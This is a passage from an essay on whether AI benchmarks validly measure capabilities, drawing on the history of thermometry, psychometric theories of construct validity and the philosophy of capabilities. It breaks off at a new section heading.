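# Benchmarks as measures of AI capabilities when there is no independent theory of those capabilities

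## What does it mean to say that a benchmark measures a capability?

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. Evaluators give the items to an AI model, score each answer and usually report the average. They can score multiple-choice items with just an answer key, but they may need to run the AI model's code to score a programming item, and they need a person or another AI model to grade an essay.

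Benchmarks began with modest aims. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces them to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which had funded grand promises about AI and wanted to know whether anyone was making progress. In the late 1980s, DARPA began to set concrete problems, publish data for building solutions, and judge the results on data the competitors had not seen. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1998, shows how little theory such a test needs. Current methods read about 99.87% of its test digits correctly, and that figure is enough for someone who only wants to know how well they read such digits.

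General-purpose AI models changed what people infer from a benchmark score. Kearns (2025) writes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were synonymous with capabilities. For example, an AI model that does well on a set of mathematics problems gets credit for mathematical reasoning. A capability is what an AI model is able to do, as distinct from how it scored on a particular test, and a company that wants help with its accounts cares about the capability. Lawmakers also rely on scores. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measurement to Meaning* that Article 51 of the EU AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying AI models by the systemic risk they pose.

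### From "84%" to "can reason"

Suppose that an AI model answers 84 of the 100 questions on a mathematics benchmark correctly. People may conclude that it would do as well on similar questions, that it is good at mathematics, or that it can reason. Freiesleben and Zezulka represent all such reasoning as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M and some assumptions A together imply an inference I. All three conclusions here start from the same measurement, 84%, but each requires more assumptions than the one before.

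The 84% is a score on one set of a hundred questions, with one prompt and one scoring rule. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) treats these conditions as part of any result. The score covers only those hundred questions, and it can be wrong even about them, for instance if the answer key contains errors.

The claim that the AI model "would do as well on similar questions" is a prediction from the record. It treats the hundred questions as a sample from a larger stock, and the score as an estimate of the model's average over the whole stock. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together suffice for this: the test questions are independent of the model (its developers did not train it on them, for example), they are independent random draws from the stock, and there are enough of them. With 100 randomly drawn questions, the usual 95% interval around a score of 84% runs from about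 77% to 91%, and with 1,000 questions from about 82% to 86%. The first two conditions are harder to meet than the third, because benchmark questions often circulate on the internet, where much training data comes from, and hardly anyone draws examination questions at random from a list of all possible ones.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of the second are less certain because they also depend on which questions were included in the benchmark. The distinction matters even when nobody has cheated, because two AI models may differ significantly on the fixed questions while the evidence does not show a difference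 across the wider universe, as NIST's *New Report* explains.

It is also hard to say which test items count as similar. In 2019 Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a large image-labelling benchmark, following the original method of collecting pictures as closely as they could. Programs did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, although their ranking stayed the same. The researchers attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets were collected.

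The claim that a model "is good at mathematics" no longer refers to a particular set of questions. Mathematics includes writing proofs and noticing that a problem makes no sense, and a benchmark of short-answer questions may test neither. The claim therefore requires two more assumptions. The first is that scores carry over to other mathematics tests, which evaluators can check by running those tests. The second is that the questions and the scoring rule represent what being good at mathematics consists of, which requires an argument about mathematics. Scoring rules can fail to represent a capability. The ImageNet competition, for example, accepted an answer if the right label was among five guesses, so a program shown a miniature schnauzer would get full marks for guessing the breed even if its other four guesses were a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan.

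Narrower claims are easier to defend. Salaudeen and colleagues ask whether an AI model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad could also solve the linear algebra questions in a textbook. The claim that it could is about a criterion, an outcome outside the test that the test score is supposed to predict. Anyone can check it by giving the model the textbook questions and counting the correct answers. There is no such direct check for the claim that the model is good at mathematics in general. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) goes further and argues that a high score means nothing unless there is reason to think it is a good estimate of performance on related real-world tasks, and that such a reason is rarely available.

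The claim that a model "can reason" is about a different capability, of which mathematics is at most a part. Salaudeen and colleagues observe that human reasoning also includes common sense, adaptability and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), and that olympiad results provide little evidence about these. Solving an unfamiliar mathematics problem can fairly be called one kind of reasoning, but people who hear that an AI model can reason will also expect it to cope with a legal argument or a muddled work schedule. A mathematics score supports that expectation only if the same ability lies behind all of these tasks. Adding ten thousand mathematics questions would narrow the interval around 84% but would not reduce the uncertainty about the link between mathematics and the rest of reasoning.

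### Constructs, and the models that connect them to scores

Psychologists use the word construct for a property, such as reasoning, that a test is meant to measure and that nobody can observe directly. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, carried this vocabulary into computer science, and they start from something as plain as height. Call a person's true height *h*. It is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that a statistical model infers from observed figures. The *n*th reading with a ruler is then

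ĥₙ = h + εₙ,

where εₙ is the error of that reading. If the errors average out to zero, the mean of many readings approaches *h*. The equation is a simple measurement model, a stated relation between observed scores and the property they are taken to indicate.

A measurement model can be false. Jacobs and Wallach cite research on the heights that people report on dating websites, where men and women both exaggerate, but men do so more often and by more. Averaging many such reports would not cancel the error. The crudest measurement model of socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others, sets it equal to income, which places a wealthy artist who earns little far too low. No amount of income data would expose this mistake, because recognizing it requires an idea of socioeconomic status that is broader than income.

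A benchmark score also depends on a measurement model, which usually nobody has written down. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that anyone who takes a score as evidence of a capability is already relying on some theory of what having that capability involves. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of the named construct. Theorists disagree about what validity ultimately is, but on this definition it is a property of the interpretation, not of the benchmark. For example, the same score of 84% can be a good predictor of how a model will do on next month's mathematics exam but weak evidence of how well it reasons.

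### The same result, or the right property

Reliability is separate from validity. Jacobs and Wallach borrow the question "can it be repeated?" for reliability and "is it right?" for validity. Their example of an unreliable measure is a statistical rating of teachers on which Tim Clifford, an experienced New York schoolteacher, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. The quality of someone's teaching rarely changes that much in a year, so the rating was probably at fault.

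The problem takes a distinct form with AI models because many of them give different answers to the same question on different tries. NIST describes a group of AI models that averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks, solving word problems about small tables and judging whether arguments were valid. Results for any given question were more consistent on the table problems than on the arguments, a difference the averages alone don't show.

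A perfectly repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. An AI model that had memorised the answer key would get full marks every time. Jacobs and Wallach discuss a case from American health care that Obermeyer and colleagues uncovered. Hospitals used software to find the patients who most needed extra care, but it ranked patients by their predicted costs. Costs depend on access to care as well as on illness, and Black patients had on average cost less than white patients who were equally in need. Only 18% of the patients the software picked out were Black. Obermeyer's team found the error, which rerunning the software would never have revealed, because they could compare the predictions with the patients' actual health.

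### What a theory of the capability would add

For most capabilities of AI models, evaluators have no independent theory of the capability. Jo and Wilson contrast the usual benchmark with a test of a program that detects a rare disease. Everyone knows that such a program should find the disease where it is present and raise no false alarm where it is absent. Evaluators can therefore choose the right way to score it. They would not use plain accuracy, because a program that always answered "healthy" would nearly always be right.

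A comparable theory of reasoning would have to rest on something other than scores on reasoning benchmarks. It would define reasoning precisely enough to exclude cases such as recalling a solution seen in training. It would also explain what in an AI model produces reasoning, which should let us predict which tasks a model can and cannot do without reasoning, and which other capabilities should rise and fall with it.

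Psychology has part of such a theory for people. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) gives the example of the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities. In this theory, reasoning covers tasks such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, judging syllogisms and planning several steps ahead. People who reason well should also tend to have good working memory, the capacity to hold and handle information for a short time, but reasoning should have little to do with emotional intelligence. These expectations are useful because test results can contradict them. Some studies suggest that AI models can score extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory. If so, either the tests are poor or the human theory does not fit AI models. Freiesleben would start from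 the human theory but allows that it may need revision.

Even a little theory about a capability can help show what a benchmark measures. Changing the names in an arithmetic problem does not change the arithmetic, yet Kearns cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which changes as slight as new names or a paraphrase could shift scores drastically. Those benchmarks therefore did not measure arithmetic alone. This conclusion requires only one modest belief about mathematics that did not come from the benchmark. Determining what else the scores reflected, and how much they reflected mathematics, would require much more theory.

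### The circle

Without any such outside belief, the justification of a benchmark is circular. The benchmark is said to measure reasoning because its questions take reasoning to answer, but the only evidence that an AI model answered them by reasoning, and not in some other way, is that it did well on a reasoning benchmark. No result could then count against the benchmark, and if two reasoning benchmarks disagreed, there would be no way to decide between them.

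Psychologists faced this circularity a century ago. In 1922, the journalist Walter Lippmann warned in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* that people easily mistake intelligence tests for something like a foot rule or a pair of scales because the tests give their results in numbers. The following year, the psychologist Edwin Boring responded to such worries, though not to Lippmann directly, by openly accepting the circularity in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*: "Intelligence is what the tests test." He meant this as a starting point until further observation allowed a wider definition, and he wished psychologists had chosen a more technical word than "intelligence".

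Boring's definition is harmless if read strictly, because a high score then means only that someone scored high on the test. But it is hard to keep to that reading, and Boring himself didn't. In the same short article, he compared intelligence to power in physics, treating it as a quantity that drives all the special abilities, which is far more than the definition contains. He also mentioned that the US Army had competent surgeons who rated low on its tests. Someone with an independent account of intelligence might have counted those surgeons as evidence against the tests. Under Boring's definition the tests could not be wrong about intelligence, so he concluded that the surgeons must have acquired their skill relatively late.

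### The argument against "general" benchmarks

Raji, Denton and colleagues gave the first widely cited statement of the problem for AI in 2021, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title alludes to a children's book in which Grover, the *Sesame Street* puppet, visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world. The paper criticises a few influential benchmarks that researchers treated as "general", meaning that they counted top scores as progress towards broad goals such as understanding language or images. These benchmarks included ImageNet and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of nine English-language tasks.

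Raji and colleagues argue that no benchmark can be general in this way, because a benchmark always consists of particular data and a particular metric. That would matter less if its makers had derived the tasks from a theory of the ability, because the theory would explain why these tasks can stand for all the others. The makers of the general benchmarks had no such theory. In their account, the benchmarks instead came to define the abilities they were meant to test. This is the same circle as Boring's, but without his explicit warning.

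This position paper bases its case on an analysis of how researchers built and used benchmarks, with no new experiment. It also allows for more limited uses of benchmarks. Freiesleben and Zezulka reviewed the later evidence on ImageNet and found that programs that rank higher on it tend to rank higher on other image benchmarks too, so ImageNet did track engineering progress. But a stable ranking is compatible with many views of what the programs are better at, and the same evidence gave little support for treating an ImageNet error rate as the error rate for image classification in general.

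Benchmark makers have been slow to define what their benchmarks test and to show that they measure it. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports on a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues of benchmarks for large language models, the AI models behind chatbots. More than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition of what they were testing or gave none, and slightly less than half were published without any argument or evidence that they measured it.

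## Can a property be measured before there is a theory of it?

People measured temperature for about two and a half centuries before they had a satisfactory theory of what it was, and their thermometers helped produce that theory. So the lack of a theory of reasoning does not by itself disqualify reasoning benchmarks. But the comparison is reassuring only if benchmark makers can do what thermometer makers did.

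### The coordination problem

Someone reading a mercury thermometer infers the temperature X from the height Y of the mercury column, using a rule X = f(Y). One could find this rule by recording the height at a series of known temperatures, but knowing those temperatures requires a thermometer, whose own rule would need checking in the same way. Philosophers call this the coordination problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that theory cannot solve it at this stage, because nobody can apply a law about temperature to actual objects before choosing a way to measure temperature.

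The philosopher Bas van Fraassen puts the problem as two questions: what counts as a measurement of a quantity, and what is that quantity? Neither can be answered without the other. Van Fraassen thinks this makes them unanswerable only if we insist on starting without any assumptions. In practice, scientists have worked on both questions together and used each answer to improve the other.

A reasoning benchmark raises the same difficulty. To learn how scores depend on reasoning, evaluators would need a range of AI models whose reasoning ability they already knew. Measuring that ability would require an already validated test.

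### Fixed points

In the 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*, the philosopher Hasok Chang reconstructed how scientists coped with the problem. According to NYU's lecture notes on the book, they started from bodily sensation, since people could feel that one thing was hotter than another. The first instruments, thermoscopes, used the expansion of a fluid to show the same order, without numbers. People trusted thermoscopes because they mostly agreed with touch, but a thermoscope could also correct touch. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to one hand and warm to the other. A thermoscope gives a single reading, which is easier to believe than the water having two temperatures.

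To put numbers on the scale, instrument makers needed fixed points, meaning phenomena that always occur at the same temperature. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman marked his thermometers by his own standards. Early proposals for fixed points included the greatest heat of summer, melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water in which a person could bear to hold a hand still. A thermoscope was enough to rule out unsuitable ones. If the fluid stopped at different marks on different days, the point was not fixed, and instrument makers could tell this without knowing how many degrees apart the marks were.

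Boiling water barely survived as a fixed point for thermometers. Its temperature varies with air pressure, so a committee that the Royal Society of London set up in 1776 recommended a standard pressure. A bigger problem was that water does not always boil at the same temperature even at the same pressure. The Swiss scientist Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air, and the purified water did not boil until it reached 112.2°C. In 1812 the chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 100.000°C in a metal vessel but at 101.232°C in a glass one.

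Henry Cavendish's solution was to hold the thermometer in the steam instead of the water. This worked well. In 1842 François Marcet found that the steam was only a few tenths of a degree above 100°C even when the water under it was above 105°C. But around 1880 John Aitken showed that steam can cool below its usual condensing temperature without turning to water if the air contains no dust. The steam point had seemed fixed because ordinary air is dusty and experimenters had not filtered it. Scientists had therefore had a dependable fixed point, partly by luck, for a century before they learned that it depended on dust.

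### Instruments that agree with one another

Two fixed points define only the ends of a temperature scale. Thermometer makers divided the space between them into equal steps, which assumes that the fluid expands evenly, but thermometers with different fluids gave different readings between those points. In the NYU figures, mercury, alcohol and water thermometers agree at 0°C and 100°C, but when the mercury thermometer reads 50°C, the alcohol one reads 44°C and the water one reads 26°C.

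De Luc tried to find the most accurate thermometer fluid by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts of water at the two fixed points should mix to a temperature halfway between them. Mercury came closest to the calculated temperatures. When the calculation gave 40.0 on De Luc's scale of 0 to 80, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. But the calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. Rival theories of heat denied this. John Dalton's implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were colder. Testing which theory was right would have required a thermometer already known to be accurate.

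In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault made progress by testing only whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other, a property called comparability. If two mercury thermometers in the same bath disagree, at least one is wrong, and an observer can see this without knowing the right temperature. Mercury thermometers failed this test, since when an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of one kind of crystal glass read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Air thermometers passed, because two filled with air at different densities never differed by more than about 0.3°C, even near 340°C.

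Even this test relied on the assumption that a real physical property has no more than one value in a given situation. Chang calls this the principle of single value. Neither logic nor experience can prove it. Scientists rely on it because they cannot accept a quantity that violates it as real.

Regnault also did not show that air expands evenly, since all air thermometers could share the same error. If two types of thermometer had each passed the test but disagreed with each other, he could not have used the test to choose between them. This was a real risk, since a thermometer filled with an acidic gas read almost 3°C lower than an air thermometer at about 320°C. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes the decision to use air as a trained judgement that the agreement was good enough for further work.

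### A standard that helps to correct itself

The link to a theory of heat came afterwards. In 1848 the physicist William Thomson, who later became Lord Kelvin, praised the close agreement of gas thermometers but objected that a scale tied to one gas was still only "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference". Thomson wanted a scale that did not depend on any particular substance and found one in the theory of heat engines. Sadi Carnot had imagined a perfectly reversible engine, one with no friction or wasted heat, and had argued in 1824 that its efficiency depends only on the temperatures of the hot body that supplies heat and the cold body that receives it. By 1854 Thomson had used such an engine to define temperature:

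T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂,

where Q₁ is the heat that the engine takes in at temperature T₁ and Q₂ the heat that it gives out at T₂. The definition mentions neither air nor mercury.

Nobody can build a perfectly reversible engine, so physicists had to connect the definition to real thermometers. A thermometer filled with an ideal gas would give Thomson's temperatures exactly. Thomson and James Joule measured how much real gases differ from an ideal gas by letting them flow through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would stay at the same temperature, but a real one cools slightly. According to the NYU notes, they calculated from the results that the air thermometer was wrong by only about 0.04 degrees at 40°C and 0.4 degrees at 300°C.

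A calculation that Hugh Callendar and Henri Louis Le Chatelier introduced in 1887 shows how such a correction can be circular and still work. They wrote the behaviour of a real gas as

pv = (1 − φ)RT,

where p is the pressure, v the volume, R a constant, T the absolute temperature, and φ the gas's small departure from the ideal. To estimate φ they needed T, which they did not have, so they used the uncorrected readings of the air thermometer in its place. This did little harm because φ is only about 0.1% for air at the freezing point of water and normal pressure. They could then use φ to recalibrate the thermometer, use the recalibrated thermometer to get a better φ, and so on. Chang adds that one small correction is not enough to justify the procedure. The corrections have to keep shrinking, and thermometers filled with different gases have to converge on the same values.

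Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. Each stage of knowledge builds on an earlier, imperfect stage and improves it in some respect, such as precision or consistency. In an example from the NYU notes, Chang looks through scratched glasses and sees well enough to make out the scratches on them. Similarly, people first trusted thermoscopes because of the sense of touch, then used them to correct it, and the air thermometer supplied data for its own correction. This differs from the circular claim that a reasoning benchmark measures reasoning because it is a reasoning benchmark, since the thermometer readings could have shown that the thermometer was wrong, and did.

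### Operationalism

Another response to the coordination problem is to deny that an instrument's readings represent a separate property. The American physicist Percy Bridgman had practical reasons to take this view. His laboratory reached pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had before. Every existing gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to devise new ways of measuring pressure with nothing to check them against. In 1927 he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". On this view, called operationalism, temperature is simply what a specified thermometer shows, so there is no unknown rule connecting the reading to something else.

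Boring had already taken a similar position in 1923, when he remarked that intelligence is what the tests test. He later supported operationalism in psychology and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), seems to have coined the variant "operationism".

One objection to operationalism is that no method of measurement could be wrong, as with Boring's definition of intelligence. The standard objection is that every new method defines a new property. Bridgman accepted this for length, where measuring with a ruler and timing a flash of light are different operations and so, strictly, yield two concepts. The philosopher Carl Hempel replied that concepts would multiply without end and science would lose the simple general laws it aims for. In the case of Regnault's mercury thermometers, an operationalist would have to treat the crystal-glass reading of 360.5°C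 and the ordinary-glass reading of 354°C as correct measurements of two different properties, and there would have been no reason to look for a better thermometer.

Under strict operationalism, any change to a benchmark's prompt or wording would make it a test of a different capability. The 84% score on one mathematics benchmark would describe performance on that benchmark alone and would be no evidence about performance on another. Almost everyone who reports benchmark scores wants to claim more than that.

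Bridgman later admitted that equating a concept with the operations used to measure it went too far, but his advice about naming still holds. Scientists may use one name for what two methods measure only if they have shown that the methods give the same results wherever both apply. By this standard, two benchmarks should both be said to measure "reasoning" only if someone has shown that their results agree in this way.

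### Useful tests without an agreed theory

Intelligence tests are a closer precedent for benchmarks than thermometers are, and psychologists built them without agreeing on what intelligence is. In 1922, Lippmann described how a tester invented puzzles that seemed to require intelligence and tried them on children. A puzzle that about 60% of twelve-year-olds could solve, but only 20% of eleven-year-olds, went into the test for twelve-year-olds. This procedure guarantees that older children do better, but it doesn't show that the puzzles measure intelligence, because many other things also improve between eleven and twelve.

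The scores were nevertheless far from arbitrary. Boring reported that people who repeated a test could not change their scores very much, and that a second test showed about the same differences between them. This consistency loosely resembles Regnault's comparability, and checking for it likewise requires no theory of the property. Even Lippmann, a severe critic, conceded in *The Abuse Of The Tests* that the scores might be a considerable help in sorting children into school classes. Later research found that they predict school results fairly well and performance at work less well.

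A school that uses a test in this way can compare the predictions with how the children do. Lippmann objected to the much larger claim that the tests revealed the quality of human beings, for which he saw no objective criterion. After a century of useful predictions, there is still no agreement on what the tests measure. Psychologists still debate whether mental attributes are quantities at all or can only be ranked as more or less. *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* applies the history of temperature to this dispute. In *The problem of coordination and the pursuit of structural constraints in psychology*, Kellen attributes psychology's slow progress partly to its failure to acknowledge the coordination problem.

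### How far benchmarks resemble thermometers

Evaluators of AI models have an advantage over Regnault and Boring because they have many benchmarks and can give the same test to an unchanged model thousands of times without it getting tired or remembering earlier attempts. They can therefore run something close to Regnault's test by writing several versions of a benchmark to the same specification and checking whether a model gets the same score on each.

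Programs scored lower on the rebuilt ImageNet test set than on the original, but they kept their ranking. In this respect, ImageNet seems more like mercury thermometers, whose readings disagreed with one another, than air thermometers, whose readings agreed. It worked as a thermoscope, which puts things in order, but its scores did not carry over from one version to the other.

Fixed points are harder to find. Scores of 0% and 100% belong to a particular test, as the ends of a glass tube belong to a particular thermometer, so they can't serve as fixed points. An AI model that scores 0% on a hard mathematics benchmark may do well on an easier one. Human performance is a popular reference point, but it depends on which people take the test and how much time they get. Evaluators could preserve an old AI model and compare all later ones with it. This would give reproducible scores, but the old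 model would resemble the private standards that Halley complained about, because nobody would know what level of reasoning it represented.

The principle of single value is also less secure for capabilities. Regnault could reject mercury thermometers because nobody would believe that one bath had two temperatures. If an AI model does well on one reasoning benchmark and badly on another, one of the benchmarks may be faulty, or "reasoning" may cover several abilities, only some of which the model has. The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt argue that some concepts, such as poverty, have too many aspects for a single number to capture fully. If reasoning is like that, better benchmarks will not converge on one value, and evaluators would do better to report several.

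Research on AI capabilities has no counterpart to thermodynamics either. Thomson could tie temperature to heat and work, which physicists had other ways of measuring, but no known law ties reasoning to quantities that can be measured independently. The lack of such a law matters less at an early stage than it may seem, since Regnault managed without one. But Regnault had steam and melting ice, which behaved the same way each time people measured them, whereas developers replace their AI models every few months and may train the new ones on tasks much like those in the benchmarks.

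Benchmarks also change, because evaluators move on to harder questions once the best AI models score close to 100%. Each time, they have to extend the scale into a range where they have no trusted instrument. In the eighteenth century the potter Josiah Wedgwood faced this problem with kilns too hot for mercury thermometers, and he measured their heat by how much pieces of clay shrank. Critics preferred other methods, but Chang finds that these were as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and the NYU notes quote the verdict that their main strength was "their agreement with each other". Benchmark makers can at least apply Bridgman's condition by giving the old and new tests to the same AI models, over a range where neither test is too easy or too hard. If they retire the old benchmark first, they cannot connect the new scores to the old ones.

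## What would make it true that a benchmark measures a capability?

Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about what makes it true that a test measures anxiety or intelligence, and the same question applies to the claim that a benchmark measures reasoning. One view is that the scores must relate to other observations in the way that a theory of the property predicts. Another is that there must be a sound argument from the scores to the conclusions people draw from them. A more recent view is that the property must exist and that differences in it must cause the differences in scores. A benchmark could meet one of these conditions and fail another, and each condition has different consequences for evaluators who have no theory of reasoning.

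### A place in a network of laws

In the early 1950s a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to say what publishers should investigate before they release a psychological test. For some tests the answer was simple. An employer who hires workers by their scores on a test with blocks can later compare the scores with the quality of the work. But nobody could validate a test of anxiety like this, because there was no fully trusted measure of anxiety to compare it with. Two members of the committee took up this case. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, begin with an imaginary test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together.)

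Anyone can use that correlation to predict sweating without a theory. But if someone offers it as evidence that the test measures proneness to anxiety, one rival explanation is that the test measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would also be upset to fail. Further results can help decide between the two. In the example, the scores also correlate 0.45 with how tense the students seem to their fraternity brothers and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with the students' career aims. These results fit the anxiety explanation and count against ambition.

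Cronbach and Meehl call such a set of expectations a nomological network, a system of laws that connect constructs with one another and with observable things. The laws may be only statistical tendencies. In their view, we clarify what anxiety is by stating the laws in which it occurs. A test measures anxiety to the extent that its scores behave as those laws predict.

They treat this as a matter of degree and show how to put limits on it. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, but scores on a test meant to measure creativity correlate 0.40 with scores on a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of scores that goes with the other. So, leaving random error aside, at least 0.40² = 16% of the variation in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the scores also correlate 0.60 with success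 at practical problems that take some creativity, then perhaps at least 0.60² = 36% of the variation does reflect creativity. The true share would lie between 36% and 84%. The lower limit is tentative because the practical problems also require other things, and the correlation might come from those instead. Evaluators could do the same calculation with a reasoning benchmark and a test of factual recall, but only if they had already accepted the theoretical assumption that reasoning is independent of recall.

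Cronbach and Meehl do not require much theory at the start. They imagine an investigator with only a vague idea of intelligence who gives people seven tests. Scores for vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and spotting similarities rise and fall together, but correlate only weakly with reaction time, finding the middle of a line and a test of touch. The investigator concludes that intelligence is skill with words. Then scores on a test with blocks, which the examiner explains in mime, turn out to correlate with the same four tests, and the investigator has to revise that conclusion. At each stage the construct has some meaning, but a loose one. They write that we will be able to say what anxiety is when we know all the laws involving it.

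At a minimum, though, some of the laws must concern observations, and the investigator must state the network openly enough for others to accept or reject it. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean attacking people and another includes hidden hostility, the same evidence may convince one that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it does not. An investigator who states no expectations has therefore not yet said what a benchmark is supposed to measure. Someone with no theory of reasoning could begin with a few rough ones, such as that AI models with high scores on the benchmark should also do well on unfamiliar puzzles.

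### A sound argument from the score to the conclusion

Cronbach and Meehl also wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". This became the central idea of a second account. In 1989 the psychologist Samuel Messick defined validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions and actions based on test scores. Michael Kane, another specialist in testing, later turned this into a working method. The tester writes out the steps from the score to the intended conclusion, along with the assumptions behind each step, and then checks whether those assumptions hold. Freiesleben and Zezulka use Kane's comparison with a bridge, which nobody can cross if one span fails, however solid the others are.

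Because Messick and Kane include actions, they also ask about the consequences of using a test. Kane sets separate conditions for basing a decision on scores, including that the decision rule is fair to different groups and does no wider damage, such as leading schools to teach only what an exam covers. A benchmark score might be good evidence that an AI model answers medical questions well but a poor basis for letting it treat patients.

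On the argument-based account, whether an evaluator needs a theory of a capability depends on the conclusion they want to draw. To conclude that an AI model would answer similar questions equally well, they need evidence about sampling but no theory of reasoning. Conclusions about reasoning itself typically do need a theory. Freiesleben points out that Kane distinguishes observable attributes from theoretical constructs, and accepts that inferences about constructs typically require a nomological network.

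Critics object that validity becomes too broad if it covers everything from random sampling to social policy. The account also does little to explain what reasoning is. It can reveal a gap in an argument that a score measures reasoning, but filling the gap requires an idea of reasoning from outside the account.

### A property that causes the scores

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. Borsboom's dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, contains an earlier version of the argument. Nobody can measure an attribute that does not exist. If the attribute exists but makes no difference to the scores, the scores measure something else, or nothing. If it exists and does make a difference to the scores, the test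 measures it.

The objection to Cronbach and Meehl is that a nomological network can give the word "reasoning" a meaning without ensuring that the word refers to anything in the world. Chemists once had a detailed theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to release, and they connected it with many observations. But no instrument ever measured phlogiston, because it doesn't exist.

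Borsboom also separates validity, which is a fact about a test, from validation, which is the fallible research meant to discover that fact. A test can therefore be valid before anyone has shown that it is. On this view, the early thermoscopes were valid long before anyone had a satisfactory theory of heat. In the same way, some existing benchmark may already measure reasoning, though without a theory of reasoning this is very hard to find out. Cronbach and Meehl look mainly at how the measured property relates to other properties, whereas Borsboom and his co-authors would have researchers study how it affects the scores. For a reasoning benchmark, this would mean tracing how AI models arrive at their answers.

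Cronbach and Meehl recommended something similar as one of several methods. If a test is supposed to measure mathematical competence, but an observer sees that many errors come from misreading the questions, a low score does not mean what the tester thought. Borsboom holds that such evidence bears directly on validity, whereas a high correlation with another test may have many explanations.

Another difference is that Borsboom does not think validity comes in degrees. On his view, a kitchen scale with erratic readings is still a valid measure of weight, and how well it measures weight is a separate question. Calling a benchmark "valid" is therefore less informative than it sounds. An AI model's score on a set of word problems may depend on how well it reads, how well it calculates and whether its developers trained it on the answers. If all of these exist and cause differences in scores,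 the set is valid for measuring each of them. Someone choosing an AI model for its reasoning also needs to know how much of the difference in scores comes from reasoning. Cronbach and Meehl tried to estimate this kind of share in their creativity example.

### What an AI model would do if it tried

If a capability has to exist before anyone can measure it, we need to know what it means to have one. Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin address this in their 2024 article, *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They draw on the philosophy of human abilities, where a common idea is that a person can do something if she would succeed on trying. In this sense, a pianist can still play the piano while she is asleep. Harding and Sharadin propose, roughly, that a model has the capability to do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". They put the word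 in quotation marks themselves, and they spend much of the article giving it a precise sense for language models.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an AI model can prove theorems but uses a prompt that asks for an answer in one line. The model writes one line each time and fails on every theorem. On Harding and Sharadin's account, this does not show that the model can't prove theorems, because it was not trying to write a proof in the relevant sense. The score of 0% correctly records what the model did with that prompt, which may be all that someone who must use that prompt needs to know, but it is poor evidence about the capability. The evaluator would have to try other prompts before concluding that the model lacks the capability, and might have to prompt two models differently to compare them fairly.

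Reliable success is easier to interpret than failure, but it can also mislead. If a prompt contains a worked solution to a nearly identical problem, for example, the model has been given part of the answer. Evaluators also risk excusing every failure by saying that the model didn't try. If success were the only evidence of trying, no result could show that a model lacks a capability, and evidence could no more refute claims about capabilities than it could refute Boring's definition of intelligence. Evaluators therefore need evidence of trying that doesn't depend on success, such as a flawed proof rather than a summary of the question.

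The account works best when X is specific. Everyone agrees what counts as success at adding two ten-digit numbers, but someone has to decide which performances count as reasoning, and that brings back the question of what reasoning is.

It is also hard to reconcile the requirement that capabilities cause scores with the view that having a capability means that an AI model would succeed under certain conditions. On that view, citing the capability does not explain why the model succeeded. The cause would have to be whatever inside the model enables it to succeed under those conditions. This mechanism might differ between AI models, in which case they would share a capability without sharing anything Borsboom would recognise as a single property.

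### Freiesleben's case for networks

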